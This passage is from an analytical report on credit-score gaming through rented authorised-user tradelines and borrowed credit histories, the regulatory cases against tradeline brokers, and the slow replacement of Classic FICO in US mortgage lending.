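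| Score | Effect of a rented account | Effect of a genuine family account |
|---|---|---|
| FICO versions before FICO 08 | Full | Full |
| FICO 08 as announced in June 2007 | None | None |
| FICO 08 as sold from January 2009 | Much smaller | Smaller, by an undisclosed amount |
| VantageScore in 2008 | None | None |

Only the version of FICO 08 that went on sale may have treated the two kinds of account differently, and outsiders cannot tell how well it did so. Quinn refused to explain the method because it was proprietary. Fair Isaac promised in a press release that spouses and other genuine users would still benefit from their shared accounts. But Quinn told *American Banker* that the change would limit legitimate users' gains as well as drastically reduce people's ability to manipulate the score. He added that some abuse would remain possible because nobody could know whether an authorised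 user was a relative or a stranger.

This makes a perfect filter unlikely. The method may give less weight to all authorised user accounts, or only to those that look suspicious, or it may do some of both. Giving less weight to all of them would resemble the deliberate underweighting in Ball's model, and genuine users would get less credit for an informative record. Secrecy gave the company some protection against brokers who would have looked for accounts that passed the filter, but it also prevented the families who lost points from finding out why.

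### Finding purchased tradelines

The redesign did not end the trade. By July 2019, according to Blumenfeld, people had bought about 600,000 authorised user tradelines, and SentiLink knew of at least 112 significant marketplaces or brokers. The average buyer had bought two, which implies about 300,000 buyers. Blumenfeld does not explain how SentiLink arrived at the total, and SentiLink sells fraud detection, so it gains if lenders think the problem is large. The figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

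SentiLink's post also describes a check that a lender can run on the credit reports of its own applicants. The lender looks for authorised user tradelines, including ones that have since ended, that match on four fields:

- the date when the card holder opened the account
- the name of the bank or other firm that reports it
- the highest balance the account has reached
- the credit limit

The issuing bank, opening date, highest balance and credit limit describe the account and not the person, so they should be the same in every file that contains the account. Suppose two applicants with different surnames and addresses both have a card from the same bank, opened on 14 March 1998, with a highest balance of $9,412 and a limit of $25,000. They are almost certainly on the same account. The lender then has to judge whether they have a legitimate connection, since a mother and her two sons sharing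 a card would also match. A card whose users live in five different states and have nothing else in common looks much more like one that a broker is renting out.

A lender can find a match only if at least two buyers of the same account apply to it. Suppose a card has had ten buyers, who each choose a lender independently. A lender that receives 5% of all applications has about a 9% chance of receiving applications from at least two of the buyers, while one that receives 30% has about an 85% chance. Small lenders therefore gain little from searching only their own applications. A bureau could search its whole database, and a vendor can search the pooled applications of several lenders.

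Matching is also less crude than marking down every authorised user. In Blumenfeld's data, 21% of credit reports included at least one authorised user tradeline, and the vast majority were legitimate. Fair Isaac estimated that there were 50 million legitimate users, compared with an implied 300,000 or so buyers, although the two estimates are 11 years apart. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate users, it would penalise 500,000 people, more than the total number of buyers. The second step, in which someone asks whether two people are connected, reduces such mistakes, but the lender has to pay for it.

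Banks have another defence, because they run the accounts that card holders rent out. Blumenfeld noted in 2019 that banks were starting to change their terms of service to forbid the practice. The advice that BoostMyScore allegedly gave to its card holders suggests that some banks were already closing accounts they suspected of being rented out.

### RCA Credit Services and FICO's simulations

In October 2008 the FTC and 24 state agencies announced action against 33 credit repair companies. Most settled, but RCA fought the case in federal court, according to *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization*, a post by Duque-Ribeiro, the head of FICO's scores business.

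RCA had promised to boost credit scores "into the 700's" in as little as 30 days by adding good tradelines and removing bad entries. Many customers never received the tradelines they had paid for. One who did told the court that his came from the wrong bank and had a limit of $3,800 instead of the promised $25,000. It raised his score by two or three points at most. RCA's records listed three customers who reached 700, and Crosby could name no others.

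The FTC's *Plaintiff's Dispositive Motion for Summary Judgment* (2010) quotes Quinn's account of FICO's tests, in which more than 95% of people with scores below 600 could not get above 700 within 30 days by adding authorised user tradelines. In July 2010 Judge James Whittemore ruled for the FTC on six of its seven counts without a trial, but found that Quinn's figure did not settle the seventh, which concerned the promised scores. The figure showed that many people could not reach 700 in 30 days, but RCA had promised the result "in as little as 30 days", and elsewhere on its website it told customers to allow 60 to 90 days for tradelines to appear.

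The seventh count therefore went to trial. Paul Panichelli, a principal scientist at FICO, described simulations in which the company added clean, established authorised user accounts to low-scoring credit reports. The added accounts rarely lifted the scores into the 700s within a short time. The court found for the FTC on this count too. Its *Amended Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2010) ordered RCA and Crosby to pay $351,529 and banned them from selling any credit repair product or service, including e-books, which Crosby was already selling by March 2010 on a new website under the name Chris Smith.

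FICO was defending its product as well as helping a regulator, but only FICO could run its secret formula on real files. The result is plausible because a rented account adds good history without removing bad history, and people with scores below 600 usually have missed payments on file. Quinn signed his declaration in September 2008, before FICO 08 went on sale, so the tests presumably used older formulas that counted rented accounts in full. The 95% figure therefore probably understates how hard the jump later became.

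*American Banker* reported in 2008 that an authorised user account could raise a score by as much as 400 points under older versions of the scoring formulas. The two figures are compatible if the biggest gains went to people with little credit history and no serious blemishes, because one good account would make up most of their file. The brokers advertised to people with damaged credit, who had the least to gain.

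FICO's tests also looked for a very large gain. Going from below 600 to above 700 takes more than 100 points, while many borrowers need far fewer to cross a cut-off. Personal Tradelines claimed that a good tradeline adds 15 to 45 points on average and sometimes more than 100. FICO's simulations do not contradict that average. At RCA's price of $950 for one tradeline, a gain of 15 to 45 points would cost $21 to $63 per point. That is more than the $15 assumed in the earlier lending example and well below the roughly $428 at which Ruth would stop gaining. But the point gains are a seller's figures, and the FTC and Colorado cases give no reason to trust them. Researchers have since measured the gains in credit files.

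### BoostMyScore and the market since

In 2019 Blumenfeld named boostmyscore.com as one of the sites thriving on the trade. On 6 March 2020 the FTC sued its operators, who agreed to settle. The company had promised to raise scores by 100 to 120 points within two to six weeks, and one of its advertisements called a tradeline "Steroids straight into the heart of your credit score". It had taken in more than $6.6 million since 2015, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Credit Repair Company Settles FTC Charges That It Deceived Consumers* (2020). The FTC's complaint also alleged that most mortgage underwriters exclude piggybacked tradelines, so a higher score would not have secured the mortgages the company advertised.

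This settlement went further than the RCA judgment on piggybacking itself. The FTC had pursued RCA for false promises, advance fees and missing disclosures. BoostMyScore's operators also had to stop adding people as authorised users unless those people would have actual access to the account. That condition fits Regulation B, which refers to accounts that both spouses are "permitted to use". The brokers' contracts show that buyers sign away the right to use the card, which makes them authorised users in name only. However, a scorer cannot apply the same test, because the brokers hold the contracts and a credit file does not show whether an authorised user can spend on the card.

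The financial penalty was small. The judgment was for $6,630,678, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it once the operators had paid $64,863, about one cent on the dollar, because they could not afford more. The case also removed little of the market. Even if every customer had paid the minimum fee of $325, the company's revenue would represent only about 20,000 sales, compared with the 300,000 buyers implied by SentiLink's figures.

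Sellers were still advertising openly in 2025. Personal Tradelines told customers that buying tradelines was "totally legal", was one of the best ways to improve a score, and let them take advantage of another person's years of hard work. Colorado's regulator found that the firm had charged in advance and had failed to give the required disclosures or describe its services fully. Under an order of 4 December 2025, the firm paid a $20,000 penalty, admitted no other wrongdoing and agreed to stop serving consumers in Colorado. The order does not stop it from selling to people in other states.

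## What credit file data show about borrowed histories

Neither the tradeline brokers nor FICO published the data behind their claims about how much a rented account adds to a score. Avery and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Board, had no product to defend. With their replica of a commercial score, they could add accounts to real credit files or remove them, then recalculate the score.

Avery and colleagues used TransUnion files for June 2003 and December 2004. RCA and its competitors had not yet started selling tradelines, so nearly all the authorised users in the sample were presumably relatives, or others with an ordinary reason to share a card. After excluding files with too little recent data to score, the sample had 232,467 people, each with at least one account of their own. About 35% were also authorised users on someone else's account. The replica gave both kinds of account equal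 weight.

The researchers measured gains in percentile points on the replica's scale of 0 to 100, where a person at 25 is a quarter of the way up the sample. They estimate that one of these points equals about five FICO points. The conversion is rough because very low scores are rare, so one percentile covers a wider range of FICO scores there than where scores are more common.

### Taking the accounts out

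Avery and colleagues first deleted every authorised user account and recalculated scores from the rest of the file with the same formula. The deleted accounts had added an average of 0.49 points to the scores of people who had them, and the median effect was zero. More than 70% of these people had over ten accounts of their own, so one or two more made little difference.

The effect was larger for people with two or fewer accounts of their own, at 4.8 points on average. The shared account raised the score by more than 7.5 points for 36% of them and lowered it by more than 7.5 points for 22%. A shared account can add the card holder's late payments and high balances to a person's file, as well as a long record.

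Authorised users were also safer borrowers to begin with. Their VantageScore, which had a maximum of 990 and did not count the shared accounts, averaged 784, compared with 729 for people with no shared accounts.

### Adding one ideal account

Rented accounts are chosen for their quality, so ordinary family accounts are a poor guide to what a broker could sell. Avery and colleagues therefore added an invented card to every file. It had been open since March 1987, with no missed payments, a $15,000 limit and a $1 balance. They set its age and limit at the 90th percentile of real accounts. The researchers regarded this card as a reasonable upper bound, although brokers could offer higher limits, often above $50,000 according to a TransUnion paper they cite.

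The average gain was 6.9 points, or very roughly 35 FICO points. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, or roughly 110 FICO points. The table's last column gives the share of subprime borrowers (the riskiest band) whom the card lifted into near-prime or higher.

| Group | Average score before | Average gain | Subprime borrowers who moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
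| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 28% |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 43% |
| Two accounts or fewer | 44.6 | 19.4 | 50% |
| No delinquencies in the past two years | 61.5 | 7.1 | 66% |
| Two or more delinquencies in the past two years | 11.3 | 5.8 | 8% |

Almost all of the 28% moved up a single band, to near-prime. Among near-prime borrowers, about 35% became prime or better.

The last two rows help explain the RCA case. People with several recent delinquencies, the brokers' main target, gained nearly as many points as people with none, but their scores started so low that few of them crossed a boundary. A rented account would have changed a lender's decision mostly for people with little history and no recent trouble, such as students and recent immigrants.

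Gains also varied with the starting score. In Avery and colleagues' plots, gains peaked at 12.7 points for people with starting scores near 43 and fell to about 4.5 points for those near 24, roughly where subprime ends. Gains were slightly negative for scores above 96. About 1% of the sample lost points, typically because the extra account moved them from the equation for thin files to the one for blemished files, where they compared badly.

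Buyers at the time paid $1,000 to $2,000 for an account, according to industry sources cited in the paper. At the average gain, that is about $29 to $57 per FICO point, and about $9 to $18 for people with under two years of history. The $15 a point in the earlier lending example was therefore about right for newcomers and too low for everyone else. Ruth has three accounts, a six-year-old card and 80% utilisation. Groups with each of those features gained 7 to 10 points on average, equivalent to 35 to 50 FICO points, and she needs nine.

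Ordinary shared cards do much less. LendingTree, an online loan marketplace, looked at people three months after they became authorised users. Even among those whose utilisation had fallen, the average score had risen only from 639 to 642. Where utilisation had risen instead, the shared card was on average already using 52.6% of its limit when they joined it. (The same article credits a parent's card for most of an 18-year-old's VantageScore of 774, so newer versions of that score apparently do count such accounts.)

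### Whether the accounts help to predict default

Avery and colleagues then refitted the formula without the authorised user accounts, as a scorer that dropped them would. They compared the two versions on a new outcome, whether people kept up payments through the end of 2004 on accounts they had opened in their own names in the second half of 2003.

Their main yardstick was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, or KS, which measures how far a score separates good borrowers from bad ones:

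KS = the largest value, over all scores s, of (% of bad borrowers at or below s) − (% of good borrowers at or below s)

Suppose 70% of the people who later default score 30 or lower, and 13% of the people who repay do too. The gap at 30 is 57 percentage points. If the gap is no wider at any other score, the KS is 57. A model that ranked people at random would have a KS near zero, and one that scored every defaulter below everyone who repaid would have a KS of 100.

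With authorised user accounts the KS was 57.1, and without them it was 57.0. Some groups changed more:

| Group | KS with the accounts | KS without them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| Two accounts or fewer | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| Three to five accounts | 51.6 | 53.6 |
| Married | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Single | 52.9 | 53.9 |
| Under 30 | 47.9 | 48.0 |

Avery and colleagues stress the gain for people with two accounts or fewer, for whom a shared card may be the only long record in the file. That reading is plausible but uncertain, because people with three to five accounts also have little history, and in the table the score predicted better for them without the shared cards. The researchers give no margins of error for these figures, so some of the differences may be noise.

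The contrast between married and single people is easier to explain. Spouses usually share income and bills, so a card that one of them owes money on is evidence about both. A single person's shared card more often belongs to a parent or someone else with separate finances. A second measure of fit, divergence, agrees in direction with the first for both groups, though the differences are small.

Dropping the accounts would also affect individuals more than the loss of 0.1 on the KS suggests. Authorised users' scores fell by only 0.3 points on average after the refit, but about 17% of them moved by more than 7.5 points up or down. Those with two accounts or fewer lost 5.2 points on average, roughly 26 FICO points. In 2008 Fair Isaac had already reversed its plan to ignore the accounts, and these results suggest that the plan would have made scores only slightly less accurate for lenders while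 taking points mainly from people with little else in their files. A scorer could probably have recovered some of the lost accuracy by choosing new variables, because the researchers refitted the formula with the same ones.

All of this describes borrowed histories before anyone was selling them. Avery and colleagues did not try to count people who piggyback, and wrote that the way bureaus store the data makes these people difficult if not impossible to identify.

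### Young adults with a parent's history

The best evidence on more recent years comes from *Nepo Credit*, a study by Alex Butler, Alan Crane, Erik Mayer and Asli Uyanik that was on the August programme of the Montana Financial Decision Making Conference (2026). The title comes from "nepo baby", slang for someone who owes a career to famous parents. Money (2026), a personal finance site, reports that the researchers, from Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, analysed 16 years of credit data.

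Credit file data show that about 16% of 21-year-olds are authorised users, nearly double the share in 2010. Young people who had been on a relative's card scored about 30 points higher than others their age, despite having no credit activity of their own. The difference ranged from 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the card. On the ordinary scale used here, borrowers in their twenties average around 680. The 30-point difference is close to the roughly 35 points that the Federal Reserve's ideal account would have added for the average adult.

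Butler and colleagues then compared people with and without borrowed histories who started with the same score. If a formula gives borrowed histories the right weight, both groups should fall behind on their debts equally often. The former authorised users were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind. For those with long borrowed histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 points. After a few years, their scores fell to a level that better matched their behaviour. The researchers concluded that borrowed histories "systematically inflate credit scores relative to true credit quality".

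Comparing borrowers with equal scores gives much better evidence about authorised user accounts than listing defaulters who had them. Avery and colleagues recount that in 2007 Fitch Ratings, a credit rating agency, pointed to such accounts in the files of mortgage borrowers who had defaulted despite high FICO scores. But more than a third of all scoreable files had an authorised user account, and people with high scores had them more often, so many of these defaulters would have had one even if the accounts were harmless.

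The inflation is real but seems modest. FICO's figures for card accounts imply that each 50 points multiply the odds of repayment by a little under three, so 30 points should multiply them by about 1.8. If a 30-point boost were uninformative, a young person at 680 would repay like someone at 650. Where 5% of people at 680 fall 90 days behind, nearly 9% of those with an uninformative boost would, a gap of almost four percentage points. Butler and colleagues found a gap of less than one. For long histories, an uninformative boost of 42 points would imply a gap of nearly six percentage points, but they found 1.7 to 1.9.

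This check is rough because FICO's figures cover people of all ages over a single year, and the study's rates would all be lower if it counted delinquencies over a shorter period. Still, the gap is small enough to suggest that much of what a formula infers from a parent's card is true of the child.

Lenders took the higher scores at face value. Money reports that the former authorised users were 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 points more likely to get a mortgage. The researchers roughly estimate that a 30-point advantage saves about $340 in interest on a $25,000 car loan and $13,265 on a $350,000 mortgage. Few people would pay a broker $1,000 for the car loan saving unless, like Ruth, they were just below a cut-off. The mortgage saving would cover the fee many times over, provided the underwriter counted the tradeline.

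Lenders that set prices by score will recover the cost of the extra defaults from everyone in the same score band. If 16% of a band has a borrowed history and defaults 0.65 percentage points more often, the band's average default rate rises by about 0.1 percentage points, so each borrower who earned the score pays very little extra.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Data on shared cards helped to predict default in 2003 but were inflating scores a few years later. Both results can be true without any change in the data, because KS and the comparison at equal scores test different things. Goodhart's law could also explain the results, if people learned that shared cards raise scores and weakened the signal by using them for that purpose.

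Suppose that a borrowed history adds 10 points to someone's score and that the person's real risk justifies only 6 of them. Counting the account in full makes the score 4 points too high, while ignoring it makes the score 6 points too low. Counting it in full therefore gives the better prediction, but everyone with such an account would still be riskier than their score implies. Counting it at 60% would correct this. Avery and colleagues tested only counting the accounts in full or ignoring them. They did not compare authorised users with other people at the same score, and they name a separate, lower weight as a subject for further research. FICO 08 took roughly this lower-weight approach.

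The samples also differ in age. Butler and colleagues studied young adults, and among people under 30 the shared accounts did not improve the KS even in 2003. They improved it for married couples, and few 21-year-olds are married. So part of the apparent decline may come from comparing married couples with young, mostly unmarried adults.

None of this rules out decay, and there is good evidence that deliberate use has spread. LaCapria (2020), writing for a fact-checking site, traced a tweet that told parents to add their children to a credit card so that they would have a score of 800 at 18. A Facebook page's copy of the tweet was shared more than 75,000 times in just over a week in February 2020. Taylor (2023), in *‘Generational wealth’ influencers are touting the benefits of parents adding their kids*, found people giving almost the same advice in many TikTok videos. The promised score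 of 800 is far above anything in the data, but the advice is free and simple, and it reaches people who would never pay a broker.

A parent who follows this advice may add a child of 13 who never sees the card. This is piggybacking under the definition used so far, though it involves no fee and no stranger. It also removes part of what made shared accounts informative, since the child's spending habits no longer affect the account. The parents' finances still affect it, and a family with an old, well-kept card can probably also help with a missed car payment, which makes the child a safer borrower.

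DeLuca, English and colleagues (2026) linked credit bureau records to census data for the whole population and found that, by the age of 30, 62% of people from low-income families had a delinquency of 90 days or more on file, compared with 20% of people from high-income families. The rates were 73% for Black people and 36% for white people. A borrowed history partly indicates what kind of family an applicant comes from, and this may be most of the information it gives a lender.

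In the 2003 files, 39.5% of white people and 19.9% of Black people had an authorised user account. Adding an invented card to everyone's file raised Black people's scores by 7.5 points and white people's by 5.5. Families' real cards widened the gap a little, adding half a point for white authorised users and subtracting a quarter of a point for Black ones. A score that counts shared cards therefore passes some of parents' financial position on to their children. In *Born to Be (Sub)Prime*, Bach, Campa and colleagues (2023) found that inherited histories raise young people's first scores, that those scores are very persistent, and that the histories affect later access to credit, such as having a mortgage, only through those scores. This fits Money's account of lenders that looked at the score and not at where it came from. The persistence fits less easily with a boost that fades within a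 few years, unless the loans people get in the meantime help to keep their scores up.

### Brokers, families and a changed comparison group

Paid piggybacking can't account for much of the pattern among the young. SentiLink's figures implied about 300,000 buyers of all ages by 2019. The United States has roughly four million people at each year of age, so 16% of 21-year-olds is about 640,000 people. Brokers could still have done serious harm among smaller groups, such as older applicants with damaged files, whom Butler and colleagues did not study.

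The mix of young people with credit files has changed too. The Credit CARD Act of 2009 stopped lenders from giving cards to people under 21 without a cosigner or the means to pay. According to the ABA Banking Journal, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that fewer young adults appeared in credit bureau data afterwards, and that the average score among 20-year-olds rose by nearly 20 points between 2006 and 2018 while older people's averages stayed steady. The spread of borrowed histories explains only a little of that rise, since an increase of about eight percentage points in the share of authorised users, at 30 points each, would lift the average by 2.4 points. The rest probably came from lenders choosing safer young borrowers.

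If the law left only the more reliable young people with cards of their own, then authorised users were being compared with a stronger group at equal scores. The gap in delinquency could then have opened or widened even if the families who share cards had not changed. The law also gave parents a new and ordinary reason to share a card, because their children could no longer easily get their own. If the 16% figure is a share of people with credit files, the law may also have raised it because fewer young people now have files. But for this alone to double the share, about half of all young people would have had to disappear from the bureaus' records.

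People with a boosted score get more car loans and mortgages, which gives them more chances to miss a payment. Some of their extra delinquency may therefore result from the boost rather than from their having been riskier from the start. Lower interest rates would make missed payments less likely. Credit files don't show which effect is larger, or whether a parent added a child to a card to build the child's score or to let the child buy petrol.

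Evidence on length of credit history, the input that a borrowed card improves, is equally hard to interpret. It counts for 15% of the FICO score, but *Credit Scores* (2024), using a separate model of default, attributes only 9% of the variation in risk rankings to it. The lower share is consistent with borrowed histories having made the input less informative. But amounts owed, which are also easy to game, account for 50% in the same model, compared with 30% in the score. If easy gaming had made inputs less informative, the share for amounts owed should have been lower too.

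The files support half of the first prediction from the theory. Borrowed histories take little effort to get, some people can get them far more easily than others, and formulas overrate them. Nobody has yet shown that they predict less well than they used to. Butler and colleagues could come closer to an answer by using their data to calculate the delinquency gap separately for each year. If borrowed histories predict less well as more people use them, the gap should have widened after 2010, as the share of young authorised users doubled, and widened faster once the advice to parents went viral. If the gap stayed the same, that would mean the formulas had overrated these accounts all along, and a scorer could correct that by lowering their weight once.

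## How slowly lenders replace old scores

A new scoring formula that gives less weight to borrowed credit histories protects only the lenders that adopt it. FICO 8, released in January 2009, reduced the gain from rented accounts. Nearly 18 years later, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, still accept loans scored with older formulas, and until 2026 they accepted only those.

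### What each version changed

FICO and VantageScore have each released several versions since 2009. Experian's *What You Need to Know About the New FICO® 10 Scores* dates FICO 9 to 2014, and FICO (2020) announced FICO 10 and its variant 10T together. The T stands for trended data, a record of balances over time. The last column of the table shows the time from a version's release to its use in loans that lenders sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

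| Version | Released | Change that bears on gaming | Lag before use in these mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO 8 | 2009 | Smaller gain from rented accounts | Never used, almost 18 years so far |
| VantageScore 3.0 | 2013 | Ignores debts in collection once paid | Never used, 13 years so far |
| FICO 9 | 2014 | Ignores debts in collection once paid | Never used, 12 years so far |
| VantageScore 4.0 | 2017 | Looks at balances over time | About 9 years |
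| FICO 10 | 2020 | Harsher on late payments and debt | Never used, 6 years so far |
| FICO 10T | 2020 | Looks at balances over time, gives authorised user accounts less weight | About 8 years, if the current plan holds |

Ignoring paid collections gives people a reason to pay an old debt and leaves them less to gain from disputing it afterwards. In July 2026, when only a pilot group of mortgage lenders could use VantageScore 4.0, Finkelstein (2026) reported in *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T* that VantageScore was bringing out 5.0.

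### Two years of balances

Older formulas use the balance the lender last reported for each card, so Ruth could cut her utilisation from 80% to 10% by paying $4,200 the day before her statement closed. FICO 10T uses balances from the previous 24 months or more. FICO doesn't publish how the formula combines them, but a simple average shows the difference. With 23 months at 80% and one at 10%, Ruth's average is 77%. After six months of early payments it would be 62.5%, and reaching 10% would take two years.

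Someone who can come up with $4,200 before every statement for two years is probably not struggling with debt, so by then her low balances would accurately reflect her finances. Trended data also help honest people who have an unusual month. NerdWallet's *FICO 10, 10T and BNPL* gives the example of a family that puts its July holiday on a card and then pays it off, and so loses fewer points under 10T than before. Borrowers whose balances keep growing lose more points.

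Balances alone don't show whether someone pays in full each month, and as of 2023 few card lenders reported the amounts paid. Trended data also don't help much against piggybacking, because a well-kept 20-year-old card has a good two-year record too. FICO 10T addresses piggybacking separately by giving authorised user accounts less weight than the accounts people hold themselves.

Fannie Mae began using trended data without waiting for the scorers to do so. It added the data to version 10.0 of Desktop Underwriter, the software that assesses whether a loan meets its standards, according to National Mortgage Professional's *The Trend Is Not in Fashion, It's Credit!* (2016). Fannie Mae's *Trended Credit Data Improves DU Risk Assessment* explained that borrowers could offset an old late payment by paying off all or most of their card balances for a few months. That is much shorter than two years,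 and a borrower planning to buy a house could manage it, though it takes more than one well-timed payment.

The software affects whether a loan is approved, but the loan's price comes from a grid based on the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. For ten years, that grid used a score that a single month's payment could change.

### How mortgages kept the old formula

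"Classic FICO" is the industry's name for three formulas, one for each bureau. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, lists them in its *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017) as FICO 5 at Equifax, FICO 4 at TransUnion and FICO 2 at Experian. VantageScore's *Credit scores play a critical role in pricing too* dates the data behind the mortgage version to 1995 to 2000. VantageScore competes with FICO, but if its dates are right, FICO estimated the value of a shared card from people who had joined one before RCA sold its first tradeline.

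Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have required Classic FICO for nearly 30 years and began work with FHFA on replacing it in 2014, according to their *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative* (2026). RealTrends (2018) reported that the two companies had concluded a different score would bring only marginal benefits, because their underwriting software already used a good deal of other information. That argument is fair for loan approvals but weaker for prices, which depend much more directly on the score.

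In December 2017, FHFA asked the industry which replacement it preferred. Mortgage Underwriter's *FHFA Receives Industry Feedback on Credit Score RFI* recounts that the Mortgage Bankers Association backed none of the four options and asked for more analysis. The Credit Score Competition Act of 2018 then told FHFA to set up a formal process for approving scores, and the agency stopped its own initiative so it could write the rule. The rule came out in August 2019, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac invited applications in February 2020. In November 2020, while the new candidates were under review, the two companies validated Classic FICO again.

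On 24 October 2022, FHFA approved FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. According to its *Credit Scores* page, lenders would have had to deliver both scores, when available, with every loan. HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast* puts the first target in early 2024, which slipped to the end of 2025 after objections from the industry and members of Congress. In January 2025 the agency dropped that date without setting a new one.

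In July 2025 FHFA changed the plan to let lenders choose either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 for each loan. A pilot with 50 lenders began in May 2026, and on 9 September the two companies opened VantageScore 4.0 to every approved lender. FICO 10T is further behind. *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026) reports that the regulator's timetable of 24 November sets a pilot for December 2027, a limited rollout for April 2028 and general use for September 2028, when Classic FICO is to be retired. These dates are targets, as *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) points out, and earlier targets have slipped. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for the government, plans to accept both new scores from 1 January 2027.

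If the timetable holds, the regulator will have taken about two years to approve FICO 10T as accurate enough, and the score will have come into use six years after that. Lenders would then have priced loans on Classic FICO until nearly 20 years after FICO 8 offered protection against rented accounts. If the FTC was right that most underwriters exclude piggybacked tradelines, mortgage lenders have had another defence in the meantime, but it depends on someone spotting those tradelines.

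### Why it takes so long

The scoring scale was not the main obstacle. FICO 8 kept the 300–850 range, and Lisa Nelson, a vice president of Fair Isaac, promised an easy conversion with "no major operational adjustments", according to TransUnion's announcement. FICO 10 also kept a similar relationship between odds and score, but neither version came into use for these mortgages.

A card lender that keeps its loans can test a new score on its customers and switch when it likes, but a mortgage lender that sells its loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac must use the score they require. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have to coordinate any change with everyone who relies on that score. Before they can accept loans scored with FICO 10T, the underwriting software, loan delivery systems, price grids and requirements for private mortgage insurers all need updating. Investors who buy pools of mortgages also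 want to know what rates of default and early repayment to expect from borrowers who score 720 on the new score.

Investors can learn how well a new credit score predicts defaults only by testing it on old loans. In July 2024, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of past loans. The loans start in April 2013 because the credit bureaus have no reliable trended data, which shows how a borrower's balances and payments change over time, from before then. Investors therefore had to wait for a decade of history to build up before they could test a score that used this new kind of data, and they still can't see how it would have performed in the crash of 2008.

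The equivalent data for FICO 10T did not appear until July 2026. FICO and the two companies had not agreed on terms until December 2025, and National Mortgage Professional's *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement* (2025) describes the release as long delayed. Before the regulator allowed VantageScore, FICO lost little by waiting, because every one of these mortgages needed a Classic FICO score. Afterward, each further month without 10T meant that FICO had to compete using its oldest product.

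The bureaus have a financial interest in both scores, since they own VantageScore and sell FICO scores to lenders. TransUnion is giving VantageScore 4.0 away through 2026 to mortgage customers who buy a FICO score, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Credit Score Battle Picks Up Speed With FICO, VantageScore Gains*. FICO has responded by charging lenders in its preferred programme $10 for Classic FICO and 10T together. Because both new scores are available at little or no extra cost, the delay in replacing old scores is due less to fees than to the work of changing everything that depends on the score.

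The cost of the delay is hard to measure. FICO, which sells the score, estimated in 2020 that 10T could reduce defaults on new mortgages by 17% compared with the version then in use. That figure is for the score alone. The gain would be smaller for a buyer whose software already uses trended balances, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made roughly this argument in 2017.

### Picking the higher score

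Letting lenders choose between scores gives them a new way to inflate scores without changing anyone's credit file. Suppose a borrower's risk justifies a score of 700, and two formulas each miss by 20 points, independently and with an equal chance of being too high or too low. Each formula is right on average, but a lender that submits the higher score will submit 720 three times out of four and 680 otherwise, for an average of 710.

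Glowacki, Huff and Ludden (2025) measured this effect for Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, in *“Lender choice” introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting*. They took 45.2 million mortgages from 2013 to 2023 that had both scores and assumed that lenders would always submit the higher one. The average was 755 on Classic FICO, 765 on VantageScore 4.0 and 775 on the higher of the two. VantageScore's higher average accounts for 10 points of the 20-point rise over Classic FICO, and a change of scale could correct that part. The other 10 points come from choosing the higher score for each mortgage.

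They then compared the share of loans in each score band that ever fell 90 days behind:

| Score band | Classic FICO | VantageScore 4.0 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640–659 | 11.3% | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| 680–699 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| 720–739 | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| 780 and above | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

In the 680–699 band, about 1.8 million of the 3 million borrowers moved up because their VantageScore was higher, and only 5.5% of them defaulted. Another 625,000 moved in from lower bands, and 9.3% of them defaulted. The 1.2 million who stayed had no higher score, and 9.6% of them defaulted. These moves raised default rates by about 30% across all bands, although the loans and the total number of defaults were the same.

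VantageScore's *Mortgage Credit Score Competition vs. the Myth of "Credit Score Gaming"* (2026) argues that choosing between scores isn't gaming, because a borrower doesn't become likelier to default when another validated model gives a different number, and because Congress wanted competition. The first point is true of each borrower, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge by score band. If lenders pick the higher score, the borrowers in a given band are riskier on average but pay the same fee. Glowacki and colleagues cite an estimate from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that the two companies would lose 10% to 13% of their guarantee fees, which they charge for covering defaults. If they raised fees to make up the loss, borrowers whose two scores agree would pay more without benefiting from the choice.

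The estimate is an upper limit on shopping in one sense, since some lenders will use a single score for simplicity. It is also incomplete, because the data include only people whom lenders approved under Classic FICO. Such records therefore can't test the supporters' other main argument, that the new scores will widen access. HUD, the federal housing department, expects the new scores to help creditworthy people whom older systems overlooked, and VantageScore says that its model identifies millions of them. FICO's *Statement on FHFA’s Interim Lender Choice Policy, announced Tuesday July 15th* counters that VantageScore reaches more people by scoring those with as little as one month of credit history.

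Both companies have a commercial interest in which score lenders use. VantageScore says that FICO commissioned a 2026 Milliman study comparing VantageScore's score with FICO's 10T. FICO's statement also complains that the bureaus control the price of both products. But its point that lenders who sell their mortgages keep none of the risk holds regardless of FICO's interest. Those lenders have a reason to want the higher score, while a lender that bears the losses has a reason to want the more accurate one.

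Earlier proposals would have limited lenders' choice of score. One option in the 2017 consultation would have let each lender choose a score but required it to keep that score for a set period. The 2022 plan would have gone further by requiring both scores on every loan. This would also have given the loan's buyer more information than either score alone, since people with one high and one low score default more often than people with two high ones. The 2025 policy dropped the two-score requirement. Lenders must use the same model for everyone on a loan, so they can't use FICO for one spouse and VantageScore for the other, but they can still switch models from one loan to the next.

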